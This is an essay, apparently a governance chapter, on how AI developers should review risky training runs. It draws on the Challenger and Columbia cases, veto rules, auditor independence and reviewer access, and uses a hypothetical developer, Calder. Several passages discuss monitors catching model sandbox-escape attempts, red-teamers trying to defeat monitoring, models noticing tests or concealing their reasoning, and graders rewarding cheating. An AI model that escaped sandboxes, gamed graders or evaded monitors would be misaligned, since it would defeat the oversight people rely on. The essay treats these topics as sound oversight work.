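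Two of Calder's replies are straightforward. The security engineer found that weekend staff could acknowledge an alert but had no permission to stop the run, so the training team gives them permission to stop it and tests that this works. She also objected that all the evidence about isolation came from an older, less capable model, so the authors agree to repeat the tests on a checkpoint from the new run after its first week.

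The authors and the researcher still disagree about the monitor after two exchanges. The authors say the new attempts were unrealistically subtle, and that other safeguards would have stopped the 12 that the monitor missed. The researcher replies that the plan counts the monitor as a separate line of defence, and that nobody has tested the other safeguards on those 12. It is better to send such a disagreement to the people deciding than to keep negotiating until the more tired side gives way.

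### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued on a call with NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the rockets' joints and let hot gas escape. Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without the engineers, to support the launch. A seal failed the next day and all seven astronauts died.

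*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that favours requiring several groups to sign off on risky decisions, argues that such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch because the engineers could advise but had no veto. But the veto would have had to belong to the engineers themselves. Their company, Thiokol, effectively had one already, since a NASA official had said on the call that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, and Thiokol's managers gave it up. Sending the engineers' objection to the people making the final decision might also have been enough, since the presidential commission on the accident found that they didn't know about it.

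The engineers could have made a stronger case. Much of the discussion concerned flights with damaged seals, and among those flights the link between damage and temperature looked weak. Including the flights without damage makes the link far clearer. In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The engineers had only hours to prepare, and they might well have found the pattern if they had had a few days and a statistician.

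In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of another shuttle, Columbia, 82 seconds after launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The engineers needed pictures to show that the wing was damaged, but had to prove that need before they could get any. One engineer wrote an email warning of grave danger but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

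In both cases the engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face breach, worried that the newest models were not adequately monitored during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that the company added no security measures. A rule requiring a written reply to each objection would at least have exposed that the executives gave a scheduling reason but no technical one.

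### Separating technical judgement from the schedule

The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. It would own the technical requirements, decide every request for an exception, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA now has separate chains of authority for engineering, safety and health alongside the one that manages each project. Anyone who disagrees with a decision and can't support it may file a formal dissent. Managers in the project chain and the relevant separate chain then take the dissent to higher levels together until they agree, if necessary up to NASA's administrator.

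The administrator can still overrule everyone. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might come off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, though that is little evidence that Griffin was right. He did know about the objections and take responsibility for rejecting them, an opportunity the people responsible for launching Challenger never had.

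Under OpenAI's guidelines, each safety case goes to three company executives, each of whom can veto the run: the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. It is not clear that any of them would meet the Columbia investigators' requirement of having no responsibility for the schedule. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the little-known newsletter aidatumpoint, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in mid-2026, who reported to the chief research officer. If that is still the case, the head of safety may have to veto a run that a superior wants.

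OpenAI also wants the senior leader of each run to be accountable for its safety case and for the handling of any incident, and counts this in performance reviews. This gives leaders a reason to take safety seriously, but it might also encourage them to argue that an incident was minor. Somebody else should therefore decide how severe an incident was.

People who fear for their jobs may not write an honest dissent. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including a co-leader of its safety case programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure where the limits were. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three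 safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI is, employees who don't know exactly what the three did may become more cautious. A developer could reduce the problem by stating in writing that nobody can be punished for the content of a dissenting report, and by telling dissenters which outsiders they may consult.

### Who can stop a plan?

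A simple case shows the effect of a decision rule. Suppose three people judge a plan, and each independently objects to half of all flawed plans and a tenth of all sound ones. If any one of them can veto, a plan goes ahead only if nobody objects. That happens for 12.5% of flawed plans (0.5³) and about 73% of sound ones (0.9³), so the group stops 87.5% of flawed plans but also holds up about 27% of sound ones.

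If a majority must object, the group stops 50% of flawed plans and delays only 2.8% of sound ones. The table compares these rules with others, using the earlier figures of $1bn for the loss averted and $50m for each false alarm. It leaves out the cost of the reviewers' time.

| Decision rule | Flawed plans stopped | Sound plans held up | Average gain per plan if 5% are flawed | Average gain per plan if 1% are flawed |
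|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three can veto | 87.5% | 27% | $31m | −$5m |
| Majority of three must object | 50% | 2.8% | $24m | $4m |
| All three must object | 12.5% | 0.1% | $6m | $1m |
| Advice only, to a leader who acts on 80% of correct objections and 30% of wrong ones | 70% | 8% | $31m | $3m |
| Advice only, to a leader who acts on 20% of all objections | 17.5% | 5% | $6m | −$1m |
| Any one of three can veto, then the board must approve | 90% | 31% | $30m | −$6m |

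Letting any one reviewer veto a plan works better than a majority vote if more than about 3% of plans are flawed. A majority vote may be enough for a routine run, but the first run with a new kind of training probably justifies giving each reviewer a veto.

Advice can work as well as vetoes if the leader listens and has good judgement. In the example, advising a discerning leader brings as much benefit as a veto when 5% of plans are flawed and more when 1% are, because the leader can reject false alarms. But a leader under pressure to launch may act on very few objections, which loses most of the benefit. Vetoes protect against this but cause more delays.

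They also protect less than the table suggests, because people tend to miss the same flaws. If each of the three people spots 80% of the easier half of the flaws and 20% of the harder half, a single-veto rule stops only 74% of flawed plans. Even if their errors are independent, the rule stops only 58% if they are reluctant to veto and do so for just half of the flaws they see.

The row for board approval assumes that directors object to 20% of the flawed plans that reach them and 5% of the sound ones, because they know less about the details and rarely have time to read everything. At these rates, requiring board approval slightly lowers the average gain. The reason to involve directors is that they may want something different from the executives. If all three veto holders are eager to start a run, their errors are no longer independent, and a board with a duty to the public may be the only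 body inside the company willing to refuse.

OpenAI has given its board different roles over time. Under its December 2023 rules, executives decided on releases but the board could overrule them, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight*. The September 2026 guidelines give internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, access to the safety case, and give auditors enough access to check its contents. OpenAI says that under its November 2026 policy, its decisions on whether safeguards are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by that committee. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that veto power doesn't all sit at one level of management. This seems right, though the staff's veto should probably require several signatures, since letting any one of hundreds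 of employees use it would stop almost everything.

Outsiders have no vote under the guidelines. iXBT reports that an outside assessor's findings can directly affect a model's safety case, and a damning finding might well persuade one of the three executives to use a veto, but the company decides what the finding means. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, says only that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts. The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. The November policy does require a review before a model enters either stage.

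A veto also needs rules about how it ends. The person using it should have to state in writing what would lift it. Otherwise, the veto can become an indefinite delay that nobody has to justify. A training team that thinks a veto is unreasonable should appeal to someone above the veto holder who is not responsible for the run. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* also proposes an emergency button that would let each of several groups halt work immediately, until people have had time to consider. It makes sense to give more people that button than a lasting veto, because a short pause is much less disruptive.

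At Calder, the three executives meet on 20 March and read the plan with the objections and replies. The research lead and the chief scientist are ready to approve the run, but the head of safety vetoes it until the monitor catches at least 95 of 100 new escape attempts, written by people who have never worked on the monitor. The engineers improve the monitor, and on 30 March it catches 97. The run starts the next day, nine days late, and the delay costs about $32m. Under a majority rule, the run would have started on time with a monitor that missed about a quarter of the attempts.

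### Recording the decision and reopening it

After a major review, NASA's decision-maker signs a memorandum that sets out what the project may do next and on what conditions. A developer's record should also contain the plan as approved, every objection with its reply, and the names of those who disagreed. It would help if each person also wrote down how likely they think it is that the plan contains a serious error. After a few dozen rounds, the company could check whether the plans with the highest estimates were the ones that went wrong. A later section covers publication.

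The record should also list the assumptions the approval depends on. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. For models under EU law, it updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has materially undermined those reasons. But it first completes a new risk assessment, and the model may remain in use in the meantime.

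The September guidelines are stricter about training. If a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI is to immediately activate its plan for pausing every affected run. The review takes place while the run is stopped, so the burden is on showing that training is safe to resume, as the Columbia investigators thought it should be.

For a serious incident, the guidelines also call for an investigation of how the behaviour arose. Researchers can remove one element of the training and see whether the behaviour still appears, or rerun the model many times from the same point to measure how often it recurs. Staff are to receive regular updates and can ask for the original transcripts. OpenAI intends to publish the conclusions afterwards and to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. thezvi would also count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard stopped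 it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. A reviewer would want to know about such attempts because they show that the safety case now depends on fewer safeguards than its authors assumed.

The decision to resume work deserves as much care as the decision to start it, and the pressure to approve is greater because chips are idle and staff are waiting. Help Net Security reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. This is better than deciding on all workloads at once, because safe work can restart early without anyone having to approve risky work along with it. Not For Private Gain argues that the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI must answer for how quickly the company resumed training and testing, because state attorneys general had secured commitments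 from OpenAI about this type of decision.

Calder meets its first condition after a week, when the isolation tests on the new checkpoint go well. In the third week, another checkpoint turns out to be much better at finding software flaws than assumed in the plan. The record lists that assumption, so the on-call engineer pauses the run without asking anyone. The two dissenters spend three days re-examining only the claims that depend on it. They find that the monitor still works but the isolation tests are out of date, and the head of safety refuses to let the run resume until the team has repeated them. The isolation fails the new tests. Calder goes back to the checkpoint from the end of the second week and strengthens the sandbox, and the training team submits a revised plan.

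## Who should review, and how many people does it take?

Calder's two dissenters were a security engineer and a researcher who designs model tests, so their expertise suited a plan to train a model on computer networks. If the model had been for designing proteins, they could easily have missed the plan's worst danger. A developer has to match reviewers to the plan, give them enough time, and make sure they don't lose money by being honest.

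### Skills

Most large training plans raise nearly all of the questions in this table. The last column is a rough guide.

| Skill | A question that requires it | Who is most likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Could the graders reward cheating? | Colleagues at the developer, a few nonprofits |
| Evaluation design | Do the tests measure what the plan claims? | Nonprofits, government institutes, some academics |
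| Security | Could a model get out of its sandbox? | Security firms, government institutes, the developer's security team |
| Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model | Does the model recognise tests without mentioning it? | Colleagues, specialist firms, academics |
| Domain risks, such as biology | Would the model's help make a real difference to an attacker? | Specialist nonprofits, government institutes, academics |
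| Safety argument | Do the narrower claims establish the top claim? | Safety engineers from other industries, some academics |
| Audit method | Do staff follow the procedure on a normal Tuesday? | Internal auditors, accounting firms |

Colleagues know the systems best and can start right away. Internal auditors are good at checking procedures, but most would struggle to tell whether a grader rewards cheating. Academics may know the most about a narrow subject, but they have other duties and can't always set them aside when a developer moves a training run to an earlier date.

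Government institutes can have information that nobody else is allowed to see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in classified areas. Britain's AI Security Institute has been hiring since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

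The Forum also finds that few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at drawing out a model's abilities. Reviewing a safety case takes another skill, the ability to notice circular arguments, one-sided use of evidence, and a lack of evidence of danger being treated as evidence of safety. An engineer from the nuclear industry could spot that last mistake without knowing any RL, but it might take an RL specialist to see that the evidence is missing because nobody ran the right test.

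Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers but does not conduct them. He suggests building "dream teams" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). A team might combine people from an accounting firm, a security firm, a safety nonprofit and a university. A developer might want two people for each of the seven skills, so that no specialist goes unchallenged. If each reviewer is strong in two skills, the team needs seven people. It could be smaller if the biologist joined only for plans that involve biology.

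### How big the teams are

METR has six people working inside Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also work as an evaluator there.

Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo's team has six people. According to thezvi, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far and plans to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the inside of models during training.

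These are small organisations. METR had 20 employees in March 2024 (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026 (CNBC, 2026). It lists 27 technical staff by name. The team at Anthropic has more than a fifth as many people. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Apollo Research had three people in San Francisco in May and aimed for more than ten by the end of the year (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

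METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed about $71m over the previous six months, whereas it received $13.6m in contributions in all of 2024. Less than a year before the announcement, METR (2025) had hoped for about $5m for each of its main lines of work. At the earlier figure of $7.5m a year for a team of six, $71m would pay for a team at each of the six companies in the White House Accord for about 19 months. But those teams would need 36 people, more than METR's entire technical staff, so hiring probably limits METR more than money does at the moment.

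A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that nonprofits, security firms and audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, and that what's missing is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. This is probably right about security and audit methods, but judging by the numbers above, there also seems to be a shortage of talent in RL and evaluation design.

Some tests also need expensive materials. One evaluator wanted to use unpublished software flaws in tests, but a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

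METR's record gives some idea of what an organisation of this size can produce. METR's *Updates* lists eight assessments of individual companies between March and early November 2026: four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or parts of them, two tests of models before release, and two attempts to defeat a company's monitoring. METR also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach and assessed four developers together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That assessment covered one month and drew on six sets of benchmark tests and eight open-ended tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). None of these ten projects appears to have been a review of a training plan before the run began.

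### What six people can do in a quarter

If a quarter has 60 working days, a team of six has 360 person-days. If 40% of that time goes on learning the company's systems, attending meetings and writing reports, the team could spend the remaining 216 person-days as follows.

| Task | Assumed effort | Amount per quarter | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a training plan | Two people for ten days, half of it checking evidence | 4 plans | 80 |
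| Try to defeat a monitoring system | Two people for three weeks | 2 systems | 60 |
| Investigate an incident | Four people for two weeks | 1 incident | 40 |
| Read records of model activity | 80 sessions per person per day | 2,880 sessions | 36 |

The three weeks for monitoring match what METR has done. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors, and two people, one of them from Redwood, spent the same time attacking OpenAI's. The incident figure is about twice the time investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, to allow for analysis and writing. The other figures are guesses.

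Four plans a quarter might cover all of one developer's largest runs, but not every change to a model's tools or permissions. The team has no spare time, so a second incident would displace two of the four plan reviews. Finding no escape attempts in 2,880 sessions would give only limited reassurance, as with the 3,000 sessions in the subversion example. If the developer's models ran a million sessions that quarter, people would have read less than 0.3% of them. AI models can search the rest, but the team would then have to measure how much those models miss.

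Plan reviews alone would need few people. Suppose six developers each write 12 major plans a year, and each review takes 20 person-days, for a total of 1,440 person-days. A reviewer who works 240 days a year and spends 40% of them on other duties has 144 left for reviews, so ten reviewers could handle every major plan in the industry. If each developer submitted 100 plans a year, it would take about 83. A group of only ten would bring the same blind spots to every developer, so it would be better to have more people, some of them part-time.

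### Can six people cover a frontier developer?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag when Anthropic announced METR's access. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners who rely on decades of established process, and he expected METR's team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in late 2025. Even if it has not grown since, that is one METR reviewer for every 500 employees.

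Krell is right about coverage, but a team can choose to review fewer areas. Suppose a developer's work falls into 20 areas, with serious flaws spread evenly among them. A team that looks briefly at all 20 might find 10% of the flaws. If it instead studies five closely and finds 60% of the flaws there, it finds 15% of the total. A team that knows where past incidents began might pick five areas that contain half of the flaws, and at the same 60% rate it would find 30% of the total.

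Reviewing a few areas in depth is better than reviewing everything quickly only if the reviewers have a real say in where to look. If the developer chooses the five areas, it may steer the team to ones with few flaws. If those areas contain only a twentieth of the flaws, the team finds 3% of the total, which is less than it would find by looking quickly at everything.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within one selected training run and the access they agreed on. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

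A small team could choose most of the areas it studies using its own judgement and pick one or two at random each quarter. The random picks would sometimes waste its time, but no part of the company could be sure of avoiding review. The team should also list the areas it did not examine, because its findings do not show that those areas are safe.

### Who chooses the reviewers, and who pays them?

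Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. The classic warning about this is the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25m for the audit and $27m for consulting and other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

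Accenture, which began as Andersen's consulting arm and separated from it before the collapse, now has a similar mix of roles at Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1bn in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

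An auditor hired by the company it reviews can feel pressure to write a favourable report even if nobody asks for one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to wonder whether it will lose business if its report is unfavourable. Laws that require audits can leave this problem in place. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028. The company under audit will therefore still hire the auditor.

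### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year and measure emissions. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test another arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

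The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a new scheme. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

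Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, many by a narrow margin. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them. Under the new scheme, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the change did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

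Gujarat's rules already included many of the usual safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, a team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. Evidently these rules were not enough while the plants paid their auditors.

The researchers also tried doubling the number of government inspections, from about two a year to four. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives the preliminary finding that inspectors cited more violations but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this is because several steps still lay between an inspection and a penalty. In the break-even formula, the inspections raised the detection rate, but the chance that anyone acted on a finding stayed low.

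Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, though they have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. There are also good reasons to doubt that the package would work for AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney two weeks later, but a training plan has no equivalent measurement. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers and not many more qualified evaluators.

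Repeat checks look like the easiest part to copy. A second team could redo one review in five without seeing the first team's conclusions. A reviewer who goes easy on a developer ten times would then have an 89% chance of having at least one of those reviews redone. Paying for accuracy is riskier, because it could encourage false alarms.

### Ways to fund reviewers

| Source of money | Who would normally choose the reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
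|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fees | The developer | Work can start at once | A harsh report may cost the reviewer a client |
| Donations | The reviewer and developer, by agreement | The reviewer has no paying client to please | Donors can stop giving, and may have views of their own |
| Levy on developers | An independent fund | No single company can punish a reviewer | Companies can leave unless a law makes them pay |
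| Government | A public body | The law can give reviewers a right of access | Budgets and priorities change with elections |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer loses money if reviewers miss a flaw | It has no reason to care about losses it doesn't cover |

METR and Apollo have taken opposite approaches to funding. METR relies mostly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers. It took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face breach. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses, and a company could put pressure on METR by threatening to withdraw that access.

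Apollo generally charges a fair market rate because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry, and it refuses any fee that depends on the outcome (Apollo Research, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). In January 2026 it announced that it would leave its nonprofit sponsor and become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, *Our blog*). Apollo also sells software for monitoring AI agents while assessing whether OpenAI's own safeguards would detect subversion. This is a serious conflict only if OpenAI is a likely customer, but Apollo's report should mention it either way.

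Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. For each of the largest companies, that would have been between $10m and $50m in 2025. At $7.5m per team of six, each company's share would pay for one to six teams. The fund shares two of the main features of the Gujarat scheme. Its governance is its weak point, since the companies could still influence the fund together. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

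Insurance is the least developed option. The *Fortune* commentary argues that insurers have no trusted way to judge catastrophic AI risks, though one specialist insurer has donated to AVERI. A government could also license evaluators and let developers choose among them. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes this idea, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. Licensing would help only if lenient evaluators risked losing their licences.

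### Shares, salaries and the next job

Many of the people best able to review a developer used to work for one and may still own shares in it. If a reviewer holds $2m of a developer's stock, and publishing a finding would lower the stock's value by 5%, the reviewer would lose $100,000 by publishing it.

Reviewers cannot always sell their shares in a developer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner, but the company allowed sales only occasionally and would not let her donate them. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of her equity. Apollo does not let anyone with a financial interest in a company work on that company's evaluation. A developer's own reviewers will often be shareholders too, but the developer could at least pay them in cash rather than equity from now on.

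A reviewer may also hope to work for the developer one day. Kahn notes that developers often lure away people with the right mix of skills by offering a lot of money. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, but base salary leaves out equity, which can be worth far more at a fast-growing company.

A cooling-off period makes a reviewer wait before joining a company they have reviewed. US law in effect imposes a one-year wait on auditors who want to become senior finance executives at a client. One year seems about right for AI reviewers too. A longer ban would put off good applicants, and reviewers' knowledge would be badly out of date by the time it ended. Reviewers should have to report any job talks immediately and leave the team while the talks continue.

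Developers can buy whole organisations as well as hire individuals. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, and Goodfire turned it down. Few evaluators will get an offer like that, but the owners of a for-profit one may have the possibility in mind when they write their reports.

### How long should reviewers stay?

New reviewers are slow because they have to learn a developer's systems, and long-serving ones may grow too friendly with the people they review. If learning the systems takes a month, a team that stays four months, like Apollo's, spends a quarter of its time learning, while someone who stays 18 months spends about 6%.

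Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. After Enron, three former heads of the US securities regulator supported a similar rule, but Congress left it out of the 2002 reform. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little if the company can pick another lenient auditor.

Replacing reviewers gradually is probably best. If a team of six replaces two members every six months, each person stays for 18 months and at least four people always know the systems. The newcomers can also ask about things the others have stopped noticing.

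Replacing the whole reviewing organisation every few years would let a new team re-examine the previous team's conclusions. It would also give another organisation access to the developer's secrets, and small nonprofits are attractive targets for attackers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its public model access and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Because so few organisations are qualified, the replacement may also have worked recently for one of the developer's competitors.

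## What must reviewers be able to see and publish?

Reviewers can judge only what developers let them see, and they have to publish their findings before outsiders can act on them. Developers have reasons to limit both access and publication, because the details that reveal a danger may also be trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI set quite different limits in the agreements they announced in autumn 2026.

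### What each kind of access can show

Suppose Calder claims that its new model doesn't try to escape from its sandbox. A reviewer could conclude different things about this claim from each kind of access.

| Access | What a reviewer can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the model tried to escape in these tests | Whether it behaved well because it recognised a test |
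| Written reasoning | Whether the model considered escaping, or noticed the test | Whether the written reasoning is what drives its actions |
| Checkpoints | Whether the tendency grew, shrank or vanished during training | What caused the change |
| Training data and graders | Whether training rewarded escape attempts | Whether the model learned to make them |
| Incident records | Whether staff caught attempts in real use, and how quickly | How many attempts nobody recorded |
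| Private staff interviews | What staff know or suspect but never wrote down | Whether their accounts are accurate |

Outside testers have mostly worked through an API, which lets them send questions to a model and get answers back. If they can also read the model's reasoning, finding no misbehaviour is stronger evidence that there was none. Charnock and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which monitors' average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% when they could read the reasoning. A reviewer might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a set of records contains misbehaviour. If a monitor that catches 52% of cases finds nothing, that chance falls to about 5%. If the monitor catches 80%, it falls to about 2%.

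This advantage may not last. OpenAI's Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes when it does.

Checkpoints let a reviewer see how a model's behavior changes during training. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A reviewer who saw only the last checkpoint would not know that the rate had risen, or which part of the training to examine. Developers can also share checkpoints easily, through the same kind of API they use for a finished model.

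To find out why a tendency appeared, the reviewer needs the training tasks and graders. A sample may be enough. If a reviewer picks 60 tasks at random and none of them rewards cheating, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the tasks do. Sharing a sample gives away little, because training tasks are mainly valuable in bulk. But the reviewer, not the developer, has to choose it. The developer's own screening can't replace this check, at least at Anthropic, because Anthropic has not measured how well its screening works and has trained on some bad tasks that it caught too late.

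Incident records show how safeguards worked in real use, but they can have gaps. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Interviews can fill some gaps, especially if no manager is present. Employees may still withhold information because they fear legal trouble or feel loyal to their team, and some may move sensitive conversations to channels reviewers can't read.

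A reviewer who can test live systems can also check whether the documents describe them correctly. METR found a flaw at Anthropic that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A reviewer working only from documents probably wouldn't have asked about it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors checked for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

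At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. AAL-1 was the best existing practice when Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors get more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and also assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

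At the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would assume even less and examine the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks. The main difference between the two is that only AAL-4 auditors could rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions.

Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors would have to rule out the possibility that Calder showed them one well-monitored training run while it conducted a second, secret one in another data centre. Auditors at AAL-2 might notice an inconsistency between two documents, or hear about the second run from an employee. To rule out such a run, AAL-4 auditors would probably have to account for all of Calder's computing power, and verify that the records are complete and that the model they tested is the one Calder uses. Not all developers track their internal use of computing power thoroughly, so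 some couldn't supply the figures even if they wanted to.

Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and donors to pay for research on the missing methods. They also suggest having AI systems analyse material that is too sensitive to show auditors directly. This could help, but the auditors would have to verify that the AI system had analysed the material honestly.

An audit's findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that a conclusion be withdrawn automatically when one of its key assumptions stops being true. Otherwise a developer could keep citing an AAL-2 audit of monitoring software that it had since replaced.

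### Terms that reviewers want

Charnock and colleagues, writing for GovAI, identify seven questions that a developer and its reviewers should settle before they start. They also recommend answers:

- **What can reviewers examine?** At least the monitoring of the company's internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of its models.
- **How do they gather information?** From live systems, staff and documents, with the same access as an employee who does similar work.
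- **How long do they stay?** Indefinitely, if there are enough reviewers.
- **When do they look?** Continuously, not just on set dates.
- **What terms apply?** Written rights of access, security rules, safeguards for independence, and legal protection for work done in good faith.
- **What do they publish?** A detailed report at least every quarter, over which the reviewers have editorial control.
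- **Who hears about serious problems?** A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board, and eventually a government body if the company's own governance fails.

The most important detail may be the proposed default rule for access. A developer should grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell the reviewers that reason. Reviewers could then look into something unexpected without first having to prove that it matters. The Columbia engineers were expected to prove this when they asked for pictures of the wing.

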